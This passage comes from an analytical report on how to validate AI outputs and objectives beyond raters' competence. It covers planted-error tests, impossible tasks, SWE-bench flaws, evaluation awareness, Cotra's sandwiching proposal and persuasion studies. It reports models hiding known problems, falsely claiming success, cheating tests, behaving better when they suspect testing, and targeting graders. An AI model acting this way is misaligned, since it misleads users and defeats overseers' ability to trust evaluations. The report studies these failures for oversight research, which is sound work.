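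This bound applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. If 2% of patients' messages are about doses for children, the 300 questions include about six on that topic. Even if the model fails none of the six, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on such questions. A company that intends to let the model advise parents needs a separate sample of questions about children's doses.

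The formulas also assume that every question is an independent draw. If the 300 questions are 30 cases, each reworded ten times, and the model treats all the rewordings of a case alike, they count as only 30 questions and the bound rises to almost 10%. Bowkis and colleagues make a related point about safety assessments that combine many studies. The studies may share assumptions, methods, or AI researchers trained on the same data, so a large number of passing results can be much weaker evidence than it appears.

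### Full test suites, planted errors and impossible tasks

Held-out checks are easiest to run in programming, because a developer can run a program on tests that neither the raters nor the training used. Wen and colleagues used full test suites this way. OpenAI similarly gives a model the company's code as it stood before a past change, describes the change, and grades the result with a hidden test that a person wrote. A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them.

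Outside programming, evaluators can plant an error so that they already know the right answer. They can choose an error that an ordinary user would probably miss.

Anthropic ran four tests of this general kind on Opus 4.8. In one, the model received the record of a programming session in which something had gone wrong: a test did not pass, a feature was missing, or the programmer had made a design decision without permission. A user then asked for a summary, sometimes adding that it looked like a great job. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model, failed to mention the problem 27.6% of the time. Opus 4.8 failed to mention it 3.7% of the time. (The card calls this a five-fold drop, but its own figures make it more than seven-fold.)

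In another test, the existing code turned broken measurements in the data into zeros, which distorted the averages. When earlier models failed, they usually noticed that the code looked questionable but reported the resulting numbers anyway. A user who saw only the numbers would have had no reason to object. Opus 4.8 never reported a false number on this test. It also got every question right on a test of whether models trace what misleading code does or just guess. Opus 4.7 got 25% of those questions wrong.

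Anthropic believes that these tests differ significantly from anything in the training data, so they can reasonably be considered held out. They are less similar to real use. Anthropic calls them "toy" evaluations and says the failures are most likely in long sessions, which the tests do not include. The flawed sessions were also written in advance, not produced by the model under test. A model might report other people's mistakes more readily than its own, or make subtler mistakes than an evaluator would think to plant.

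A model that objects to everything will catch every planted error, so a good test also includes cases with nothing wrong. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes pairing each verified case with a copy that changes one fact. Testers can then measure how often the model raises false alarms on the verified cases and how often it catches the errors in the altered copies.

In a small pilot with the free version of ChatGPT, Lavinda used one set of results from a chemistry experiment and five altered versions. The model spotted three of the alterations when the user simply asked it to evaluate the results, and the other two after the user added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. In one of those two, it recognised a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that was false once the units were corrected. On the sound results, it raised some speculative concerns but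 still calculated the yield correctly. Six conversations are far too few to estimate a rate, and Lavinda graded them alone, knowing which ones contained errors. The pilot is more useful for distinguishing noticing an error from repairing it, which a single score would combine.

Lavinda cites a larger test in medicine by Omar and colleagues, who inserted one made-up detail into patient descriptions that doctors had validated. Across six models and 5,400 outputs, the models repeated or elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82.7% of cases when they had no special instructions.

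Evaluators can detect some false claims without an answer key by setting an impossible task, since any claim to have completed it is false. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's models a programming task that nobody could complete. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The newest of the three models therefore made the false claim most often, and a user who could not read code might well have approved it. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour.

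Anthropic's version counts how often a model tries to cheat the tests meant to verify its program. Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post that reproduces results from Anthropic's system card, reports that telling the model not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5%. Cheating a test is different from lying about success, so comparing the 45% with GPT-5.5's 29% does not show which model is more honest.

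The sample behind Anthropic's figures may be small. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 37.5% without the instruction and 20% with it. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, the fall from 45% to 12.5% is too large to be chance, but the gap between the two models' uninstructed rates, 45% and 37.5%, could easily be chance.

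The instruction's effect suggests that the cheating is a context-dependent default rather than a fixed aim, although the instruction may also have led the model to respond as if it were being tested.

### Measured outcomes against users' estimates

Some tasks have no answer key but have a measurable outcome. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with such tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they already knew well. For each task, they randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI tools.

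Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. The data were compatible with a slowdown of anywhere between 2% and 39%, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts what the programmers believed.

Unlike the medical reviewers, these programmers had the expertise to judge the work in front of them. They were assessing their own recent work and still misjudged whether the tool had sped them up or slowed them down. Being good at a task evidently does not make people good at estimating how a tool affected their work. The trial shows that users' satisfaction cannot replace measurement, even when the users are experts. It does not show that the programmers would have approved broken code, because it measured time and not correctness.

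The tools have improved a great deal since then. In METR's 2026 follow-up, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considered both unreliable, and probably underestimates of the time saved, because some programmers no longer wanted to take part in a study that made them work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most. The follow-up therefore did not meet the coverage condition, because programmers' approval of the tools had changed which tasks entered the trial.

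### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench, released in 2023, became one of the main tests of AI programming. It gives a model a report of a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the old code failed and doesn't break tests that the old code passed.

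Some of those tests rejected good fixes. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems for OpenAI, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. OpenAI says at least six experienced engineers examined each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

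OpenAI had chosen 138 problems that a model kept failing, and 59.4% of them, or 82, were flawed. The proportion across the whole benchmark must be lower unless the other problems were just as bad, but those 82 alone make up 16% of its 500 problems. Three expert reviews per problem had not been enough to find them.

The audit also found that the answers had not stayed secret. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix for at least some of them. The two faults make each other worse, because a test that is too strict may reject every fix except one that closely follows the original. A model that has memorised the original then passes while a model that works out a different, equally good fix fails, so a higher score can reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped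 reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did its own review and now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject good work but a much weaker way to find tests that accept bad work. The second kind matters more if the concern is outputs that only look right. A company auditing its own medical answer key should therefore re-examine a random sample of the answers it marked correct, along with those it marked wrong.

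Mistakes in the answer key do the most damage when they repeat a misconception the raters share, because the company needs the key for the questions that raters get wrong.

Mistakes can also occur after the test, when results are reported. Anthropic (2025) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 because the card gave wrong figures for a set of impossible programming tasks. The company had published the right figures a month before the correction, in the document for a later model. Outsiders who want to rely on a reported score therefore need access to the test items, outputs and grading, or a third party who has had that access.

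### When the system recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score higher on the test than it performs in use. Suppose it recognises 30% of the test questions as test questions and gets 95% of those right, but gets only 70% right when it thinks a question is ordinary. It scores 77.5% on the test, but only 70% in use, if it takes every question there as ordinary.

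In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of principles against covert action, such as hiding information that a user would want. Covert actions in o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. However, the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added this suspicion to the reasoning and more common when they removed it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

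Newer measurements are hard to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's output expressed at least moderate suspicion of an alignment test in 22.1% of Apollo's samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. Forkast, a news site, gives Apollo's later figures as 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures differ by about a factor of two, perhaps because Apollo used different versions of the model or a different mix of tests. That makes it risky to read the fall to 16% as progress. The lower figure could reflect less suspicion, or only less suspicion written down.

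One of Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 shows how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a good score harder to interpret. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on a test, to see whether it would hide its abilities. It scored 99.6%, so it did not hide them. But in 52% of those samples it said it suspected a test, and in some it correctly named the kind of test. It never voiced this suspicion when it had no incentive to do badly. The score is compatible with a model that would never hide its abilities and with one that would hide them only when it thought it was unobserved.

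Evaluators can check a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a session as a test, even when its output doesn't mention one. Anthropic compared the internal activity of Opus 4.8 on matched texts, such as one describing an assistant in a simulated test and one describing an assistant in a conversation. It used the difference as a rough gauge of how strongly the model represented a session as a test, and applied the gauge to simulated programming sessions and to real ones by its employees. Simulations based on real sessions came closest to the real ones, but only about 30% of them scored at or below the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the gauge could not distinguish the two.

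To test whether this mattered, Anthropic suppressed the same internal signals while the model went through 200 test scenarios. Deception, important omissions and other bad behaviour increased moderately. In many of the worst cases, the model's reasoning identified a problem that its answer left out. The evidence is hard to interpret because suppressing unrelated signals also made behaviour worse, though less so, and the suppression lowered output quality in general. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. If so, its honesty scores are somewhat too high, by an unknown amount.

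The best remedy is to make the questions part of ordinary use. The medical company could draw them from real patients' messages, keep the original spelling and formatting, and mix them into normal traffic. It could also compare what the model told patients with what their doctors later found. Impossible tasks and planted errors are harder to disguise, because a capable model that notices an impossible task, or one oddly convenient mistake in a file, has some reason to suspect that an evaluator put it there.

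### What a pass leaves open

In the best case, the model answers 300 random patient questions without detecting that any of them is a test, and a sound answer key shows no failures. The company can then certify with 95% confidence that the model answers at least about 99% of similar questions correctly, a claim that approval could not justify. The certification no longer applies once the company retrains the model or a different group of patients starts using it.

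The company still can't certify that the model pursues correctness. A model that seeks the approval of whoever judges its answers last could also pass, if it expected that someone better informed, such as a doctor, a court or an examiner with an answer key, might later check any of them. It would not need to recognise any question as a test, because it would answer them all with that later judge in mind.

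Anthropic found hints of related reasoning while training Opus 4.8. In one case, an early version of the model had to add a promotional post to a scheduling tool. The task didn't mention grading, but the model worked through a list of things that "the grader probably checks", such as the promotional code and the absence of hashtags. Anthropic also used an experimental method that turns a network's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, these descriptions mentioned a grader even though neither the task nor the model's writing did. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, an AI classifier judged that the model was adapting to the grader at the expense of the intended task.

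Anthropic does not trust this method to give precise rates, and the figures are averages over training that may not apply to the released model. A model can also think about a grader while trying to do the task well. In the promotional post, the model expected the grader to check for what the instructions asked for. A model that pursued correctness might also think about graders if it had learned in training that graders were a good guide to what people meant.

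The two objectives lead to different behavior on questions where the model expects that no later judge will detect a failure. Tests with planted errors come closest to this situation, since the evaluator knows about an error that the user appears to have missed. A model whose only objective was to avoid being caught would have a reason to stay silent about the error, unless it suspected that the error was planted. A low rate of silence, such as the 3.7% for Opus 4.8, is therefore better evidence about the objective than a high score on exam questions.

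Nobody can establish the right answer to some questions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding what a collection of safety experiments implies about how a more capable AI system will behave. A developer cannot safely find out by releasing the system and watching for harm. A held-out check cannot include such a question because it needs a known answer to compare against. Even a perfect score on the checkable questions would not establish whether the model also pursues correctness on this one.

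## Expert baselines and the sandwiching experiment

Many medical questions have no answer key, but doctors know much more about them than the company's reviewers do. The company could ask doctors to judge the model's answers. It would then know how good the answers are, but not whether it could have supervised the model properly without doctors. Cotra's 2021 proposal, the source of the medical example, uses experts to find that out.

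### Cotra's proposal

Cotra suggested choosing a task on which a model has the potential to do better than one group of people but not as well as a second group. The model's ability then lies between theirs, so Cotra called the experiment "sandwiching". In the medical case, it would go like this:

1. Doctors write example answers and rate the model's attempts, and the company trains a copy of the model on this material.
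2. The company takes a fresh copy, and people without medical training try to make it perform as well as the first. They may use any method that does not draw on medical expertise.
3. When they are satisfied that they have succeeded, they stop.
4. Doctors judge the second copy's answers and compare them with the first copy's.

The first step shows what the model can do under good supervision. Without it, a poor final result could mean either that the non-experts supervised badly or that the model never had the knowledge. If the copy that doctors trained gives good advice and the copy that non-experts trained does not, the non-experts' supervision is at fault.

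Cotra expected the non-experts to need help. They might train other models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, split a question into parts that different people can judge, or have the model justify its answers in simpler language. Cotra's other examples included people who can't program supervising a model that writes code, and people supervising a translation model when they speak only one of the two languages involved.

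### Why the experts stay out

The non-experts represent everyone in a future where AI systems know more than any expert. No one could then ask a doctor to settle a doubtful case, so the experiment doesn't let the non-experts ask one now. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first test, extend the ban to anything experts have already written. In their version of the medical example, the non-clinicians may not consult the medical literature at any point. Their task is to get reliable advice from the model, which was trained on that literature.

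The researchers can break the rule unintentionally. If one of them knows that a common painkiller damages the liver in large doses, and suggests a procedure that happens to catch answers that overlook this, the procedure may look better than it is. Cotra asked for methods that do not depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, since they would lack that knowledge on harder tasks.

The doctors' final verdict can also give the researchers expert knowledge. Bowman and colleagues describe an inner loop, in which non-experts work on the model until they are satisfied, and an outer loop, in which researchers learn the experts' verdict, improve the method and start again. After many rounds, the method may be tailored to these particular questions, just as a company that tests 20 versions of its model on one set of questions may pick a version that scored well by luck. The researchers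 therefore aim for a method that works on the first attempt at a new task, before any expert has commented.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky thought that people who are hard to fool could check whether a method had protected people who are easy to fool, as long as researchers did not try too many times or use too capable a system. He was more hopeful about finding out what a model is thinking, which he considered a different project. Still, he endorsed Cotra's summary of his view as "cautious relative optimism".

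Hubinger worried that researchers would spend their time on engineering that mattered only for medicine. He wanted them to work directly on getting language models to answer truthfully instead. Cotra replied that a project on honesty could easily end up correcting errors that people already notice, while sandwiching keeps researchers focused on tasks where the model can do something its supervisors can't. Hubinger said this made him more convinced of the idea, though he still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

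Cotra's reply is persuasive on this report's question, because the errors that make approval misleading are the ones people don't already notice. Hubinger's concern is also fair, since we would learn little about supervision elsewhere from a method that works only for medical advice. The obvious response is to test the same method on several unrelated tasks.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that was often wrong. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to be helpful. Some questions came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The others came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen's team later used. Its stories ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

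Participants counted as non-experts on MMLU because they lacked specialised knowledge that the model might have, and on QuALITY only because they lacked time to read the whole story. The QuALITY "experts" were therefore people who could read all of it.

Five people worked on each task, and each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything and could restart the conversation to remove its earlier answers from the context. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale from 25%, a guess among four options, to 100%. The results below exclude one person from each group.

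| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People alone, majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| People with the model, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored higher working with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. They must have rejected some of its wrong answers, or drawn out knowledge that it did not use when it answered alone.

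Their notes describe how they did this. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions before the assistant had argued for any answer. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. This worked better for questions of fact than for questions of interpretation, where the assistant tended to invent things.

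The assistant also deferred to participants too easily. It accepted their corrections, which helped when they were right, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

### How much of the gap people recovered

The gap recovered is the share of the distance between unaided non-experts and experts that a supervision method closes:

gap recovered = (with the method − unaided) / (experts − unaided)

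For MMLU this is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), or about 55%. For timed QuALITY it is (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or about 63%.

Part of that improvement required no supervision. Someone who simply copied the model's answers in its best condition would have recovered about 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. The participants' own questioning and judgement therefore added about 30 percentage points of the gap on MMLU and 22 on QuALITY. (The model's best MMLU condition showed it five questions with correct answers first, a small amount of expert help.)

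If we instead compare majority votes with and without the assistant, the assistant closed 50% of the gap on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY. Voting helped people without the assistant a lot on MMLU, where different people know different things, but hardly at all on QuALITY, where everyone had run out of time.

The 90% expert score on MMLU is also uncertain. Nobody had measured experts on the benchmark, so its creators estimated what a committee of them would score. If the true figure were 85%, individuals with the assistant would have recovered 65% of the gap, and if it were 95%, only 48%, so "about half or more" describes the MMLU result more fairly than 55%. With 100 questions per condition, chance could also move the difference between assisted and unaided individuals by up to 13 percentage points. The improvements of 18 points on MMLU and 28 points on QuALITY both exceed that margin.

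Such an average also doesn't show which errors remain. A method that closes 90% of the gap in medical advice might correct every misspelled drug name but leave fatal doses uncorrected. The company would need the doctors to grade how much harm each remaining error could do. Bowman and colleagues say that a full experiment should establish, among other things, how much harm the likely failures could cause.

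### Confidence and accuracy

Supervisors also need to know when they are right. Access to the assistant raised participants' accuracy on MMLU from 57% to 75%, but it raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy, as measured by Bowman and colleagues, doubled from 6 to 12 points.

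On QuALITY it fell from 17 points to 7. A plausible reason for the difference is that participants could check the assistant's claims against the story. On MMLU they had no source to consult and often knew too little to notice a false claim that sounded right.

Majority votes with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. They made up 84 of every 100 votes on MMLU and 89 on QuALITY, and included about 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers on MMLU and about 11 of 14 on QuALITY. Someone who acted only on these answers would have avoided less than a third of the errors on either test.

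If we count a vote with maximum confidence as approval, the true positive rate in the approval equation is about 87% on MMLU and the false positive rate is about 73%. The false positive rate is a rough estimate because there were so few wrong answers, but it is far too high for a hospital to rely on such approval.

The way Bowman and colleagues combined the votes may have contributed. They multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option, which is appropriate if the participants' errors are independent. Under this rule, if three people each choose the same answer with 80% confidence, their combined confidence is above 99%. But the participants had all talked to the same assistant. If it misled one of them about a point of law, it could easily have misled the others in the same way, and their agreement would then add little evidence.

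### Where the experiment departed from the design

Bowman and colleagues state that they did not carry out the full protocol. The biggest departure is that participants saw the correct answer after each question. This helped them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, which was useful for a first study, but it removed the hardest part of the problem, since non-experts are supposed to decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough. The feedback probably taught participants little about the subjects, because the questions were so varied. Their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, and they remained overconfident.

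The experiment used dataset labels in place of experts. This makes scoring easy, but it limits the experiment to questions with four options and one agreed answer. An expert reading free-form medical advice could also object to an omission.

The two people missing from the results had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on timed QuALITY without help, higher than the model scored in any condition. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them is reasonable because sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the model on their own. However, excluding people for their high unaided scores lowers the baseline, which would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY with all five people included. It also makes it harder to see whether the assistant fails to help some people.

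Participants could only talk to the assistant, and nobody retrained it during the experiment, which limits what we can infer from the result about rising approval. If a company trained a model on the answers that such participants accepted, the false positive rate could rise as it did in Wen's experiments, so the company would have to repeat the experts' check after training.

### Simulated users and software plans

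Later researchers have applied the idea to tasks without multiple-choice answers. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied people who ask an AI system to build a website but cannot specify what they want in professional terms. The researchers' system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system revises the remaining questions as it learns the user's preferences, then writes a requirements document for the site.

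The main comparison used no human users. A language model wrote a detailed set of requirements based on each of 37 real websites. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert who had these requirements in mind but began with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. A third model scored the final document by the share of the requirements it met.

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, a relative figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the tree of questions. But Google's coding tool scored 0.464 on the same task with no conversation, so the improvement over the better alternative was nine percentage points. Measured the same way, the improvement was about 17 points for GPT-5 and two for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

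The method seems to help, at least with some models. But the experiment is a weaker test of supervision than its description suggests, because the simulated user already had the right requirements and only needed to convey them. That is easier than judging whether a drug dose is right. Zhou and colleagues say that non-experts produced "expert-level" documents, but the best average score was 0.670, so about a third of the requirements were missing. The comparison also has no score for an expert user, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap was recovered.

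They checked the simulation against real users, and human judges scored some of the finished websites. But most of the evidence comes from one model judging what a second model extracted from a third, and a simulated user may not make the mistakes a real one would.

### When experts and crowd workers disagree

Sandwiching relies on expert verdicts being better than non-expert ones. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the two differ in MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons between pairs of AI answers. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs.

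The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers and experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and the remaining differences involved ties. The 2,885 pairs are presumably easier than the rest, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. A second, smaller dataset gave similar results for a benchmark's creators and the experts they had recruited.

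Yet both groups ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out. A company that wants to know which of six models people prefer might therefore manage without experts. But Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would have an 86% chance of changing the order of a ten-model ranking, and would almost certainly change the order of a 20-model ranking. The cancellation doesn't help at all when each verdict matters separately, as when a developer trains a reward model or a hospital sends an answer to a patient.

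Disagreement among experts also changes what counts as success in a sandwiching experiment. Suppose two doctors judge the same medical answers separately and agree on 85% of them. If a group of non-experts also matches one doctor's verdicts 85% of the time, it has done as well as the second doctor. The group would seem to have failed on 15% of the answers if it were measured against perfect agreement. Researchers should therefore have several experts judge each output and report how often they agree.

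Replacing the experts with a language model, as Zhou and colleagues did for most of their scoring, may reintroduce the non-experts' view. Jha had three models judge a sample of the pairs. On the pairs where a model gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Across all the pairs, the differences were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. This tendency to side with the crowd is therefore small and somewhat uncertain, and Jha does not know its cause.

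### Knowledge or values

When experts and non-experts disagree, the experts may know something the others don't, or the two groups may want different things. Bowman and colleagues assume that both groups are "aligned", meaning that they understand the task and make an honest effort at it, and that the groups differ only in knowledge and skill. This assumption is reasonable for exam questions but more doubtful for medical advice, where a doctor may give more weight to survival and a patient to staying at home. The differences Jha found could come from either source, because the dataset records which answer people preferred but not what they knew or wanted.

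Suppose unaided reviewers agree with a panel of doctors on 70 of 100 answers. They lack a relevant fact on 20 of the other 30. On the last ten, they know the facts but disagree with the doctors about whether, say, a few more weeks of life are worth severe side effects. A supervision method that supplied every missing fact would recover two-thirds of the gap, so it would count as a partial failure in the experiment. A method that recovered the whole gap would have led the reviewers to give up their own values or to guess what doctors would say.

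One commenter on Cotra's proposal suggested that moral advice would require conceptual progress that medical advice does not. Cotra doubted this, and thought that what matters is whether the people judging an answer can tell what is going on. The commenter then gave the example of abortion. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support access to it, the non-experts may not want a training method that reproduces the experts' verdicts. The experts would also disagree among themselves.

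Moral and medical questions can be hard to judge when facts are missing, but people who have the facts may still disagree. One way to deal with this is to limit what the experts decide. Doctors can estimate how likely each side effect is and how much longer a treatment would let the patient live. Patients, or people like them, can then hear these estimates and say which option they prefer. If they come to agree with the doctors, they originally disagreed mostly because they lacked the facts. If they still disagree, the company should not count their answers as errors.

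Zhou and colleagues chose a task where this problem is smaller. The website is for the user, so the judge only has to decide whether the document matches what the user wanted. Even here, a professional might insist on a security feature that the user would happily do without.

### What success would certify

Suppose the medical company runs the full experiment on new questions. Its reviewers use some method of questioning and cross-checking the model, decide without outside help that they have succeeded, and turn out to have accepted almost no answers that a panel of doctors would reject. The doctors also find the model about as good as the copy they trained themselves. The company can then certify the *supervision method* for this task. Approval from reviewers who use the method will be good evidence that an answer is correct, because the experiment has measured how often they approve wrong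 ones.

This certifies more than a single check of the model against an answer key would, because the company can apply the method to new answers without doctors. But the result applies only to reviewers, questions and models similar to those tested. It covers questions that the doctors can judge but the reviewers can't judge alone. On a question that the doctors would also get wrong, the reviewers may have matched the doctors' mistake, and the experiment would count that as a success.

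Like a pass on a held-out check, success in a sandwiching experiment does not certify the model's objective. Yudkowsky noted that comparing easily fooled people with less easily fooled people works while the system does not anticipate the second group. Cotra accepted that the proposal was not designed to catch a model that behaves well during training and turns harmful later, but hoped that researchers would encounter milder versions of this problem during the work and learn from them.

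### Past the best experts

Sandwiching is meant to prepare for models that outperform every expert, when no expert can make the final judgment. Cotra thought a method that had worked for less capable people would have a good chance of still working then. The case for this is strongest if the method never relied on expert knowledge and had succeeded on several tasks, with supervisors of varying ability.

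The medical company could test this in three steps. Patients would supervise a model with nurses as the final judges, then nurses would supervise a stronger model with general practitioners as the judges, and then general practitioners would supervise a still stronger one with specialists as the judges. If the method recovered 95% of the gap each time, this would support using it when specialists supervise a model that knows more than they do. A fall from 95% to 90% and then 70% would be a warning. But measuring these percentages requires judges who know more than the supervisors. When specialists supervise, there are no such judges, so the company would have to assume the figure.

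Yudkowsky listed several ways the assumption could fail. The method might have worked only because the system could not yet model human psychology in detail. Training might have involved too little optimisation to find the rare answers that fool people. The test questions might have come from the same kinds of situation as the training questions, whereas a very capable system could change the situations people face. These conditions need not fail when a model overtakes the best doctor, but they are all less likely to hold as models become more capable. Yudkowsky wanted researchers who reported a success to state such conditions.

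Cotra suggested two checks for tasks beyond experts' abilities, using stock-picking as the example. Researchers could give ordinary people and hedge fund analysts the best available assistance and have each group train a model. If the assistance works well enough, the supervisors' own expertise should make no difference, and the two models should perform equally well. Researchers could also compare a model trained on assisted judgements with one trained on how share prices moved over the following year.

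The second check needs a measurable outcome, so it is a ground-truth check with a long delay. The first doesn't need one, but its result is ambiguous. If two groups that use the same assistants produce similar models, both may have learned to see what is true, or the assistants may have misled both in the same way.

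## The argument that raters cannot validate objectives beyond their competence

Suppose the medical company's model starts recommending drug combinations that no specialist would have thought of. Specialists read its explanations and approve 85% of the recommendations. The company wants to know whether the model's objective is patients' health or the specialists' approval. There is nobody better informed to check the specialists' verdicts, and the effects on patients may take years to appear.

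An argument in four premises says that approval cannot settle the question, however carefully the specialists work:

1. To validate an objective on a task by judging outputs, someone has to tell outputs that serve the objective from outputs that only appear to.
2. On tasks beyond their competence, raters cannot do this reliably.
3. Optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining errors where raters miss them.
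4. Success on tasks that raters can judge does not guarantee success on tasks that they cannot.

Therefore, human judgement alone cannot certify a system's objective on tasks beyond the raters' competence.

Under premise 4, the company cannot validate the model on easy cases and assume that the result extends to hard ones. Whether it extends depends on how training generalises, which researchers can test. The conclusion would follow without premise 3, which adds that training can make the raters less reliable, so an earlier measurement of their reliability may no longer be accurate.

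Even if the argument is right, approval can still be evidence. Suppose the specialists approve 90% of sound recommendations and 80% of unsound ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that a recommendation is sound by 0.9/0.8, which turns even odds into about 53 to 47. A rejection is stronger evidence, because it halves the odds. But if the specialists might approve every sound recommendation and as many as 80% of unsound ones, an approval rate of 85% guarantees only that at least a quarter of the recommendations are sound.

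Approval can also be evidence that an answer is wrong. In a study by Wen and colleagues, readers misjudged 58.5% of one trained model's answers. About half of the model's answers were correct, so the readers must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Whether anyone has to judge the outputs

Premise 1 covers only validation by judging outputs. The company could also study the model's internal workings or wait to see what happens to patients. Both methods would add evidence beyond human judgement of outputs, so neither refutes a conclusion about human judgement *alone*.

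Waiting for results can be dangerous. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. The most direct test of a drug combination is to give it to thousands of patients and count the deaths. Testing it on cells in a dish is safer, but then someone has to judge what the result means for patients, which may be beyond the specialists too.

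Even if the company needs only the overall share of sound recommendations, someone still has to sort a sample of them correctly. The company can calculate that share from the approval equation without anyone sorting every recommendation, but only if it knows the raters' error rates, and measuring those requires a correctly sorted sample.

### Where competence ends

Premise 2 is true by definition if competence means the range of tasks on which raters can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The disagreement is about how wide that range is and whether raters notice when a task falls outside it. A specialist who says "I can't tell" does much less harm than one who confidently approves a dangerous combination.

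*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to a fluent system that argues for a conclusion, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

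The models seem to have won by making many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

An automated system checked the persuaders' claims. The most important finding for raters is that the share it found inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

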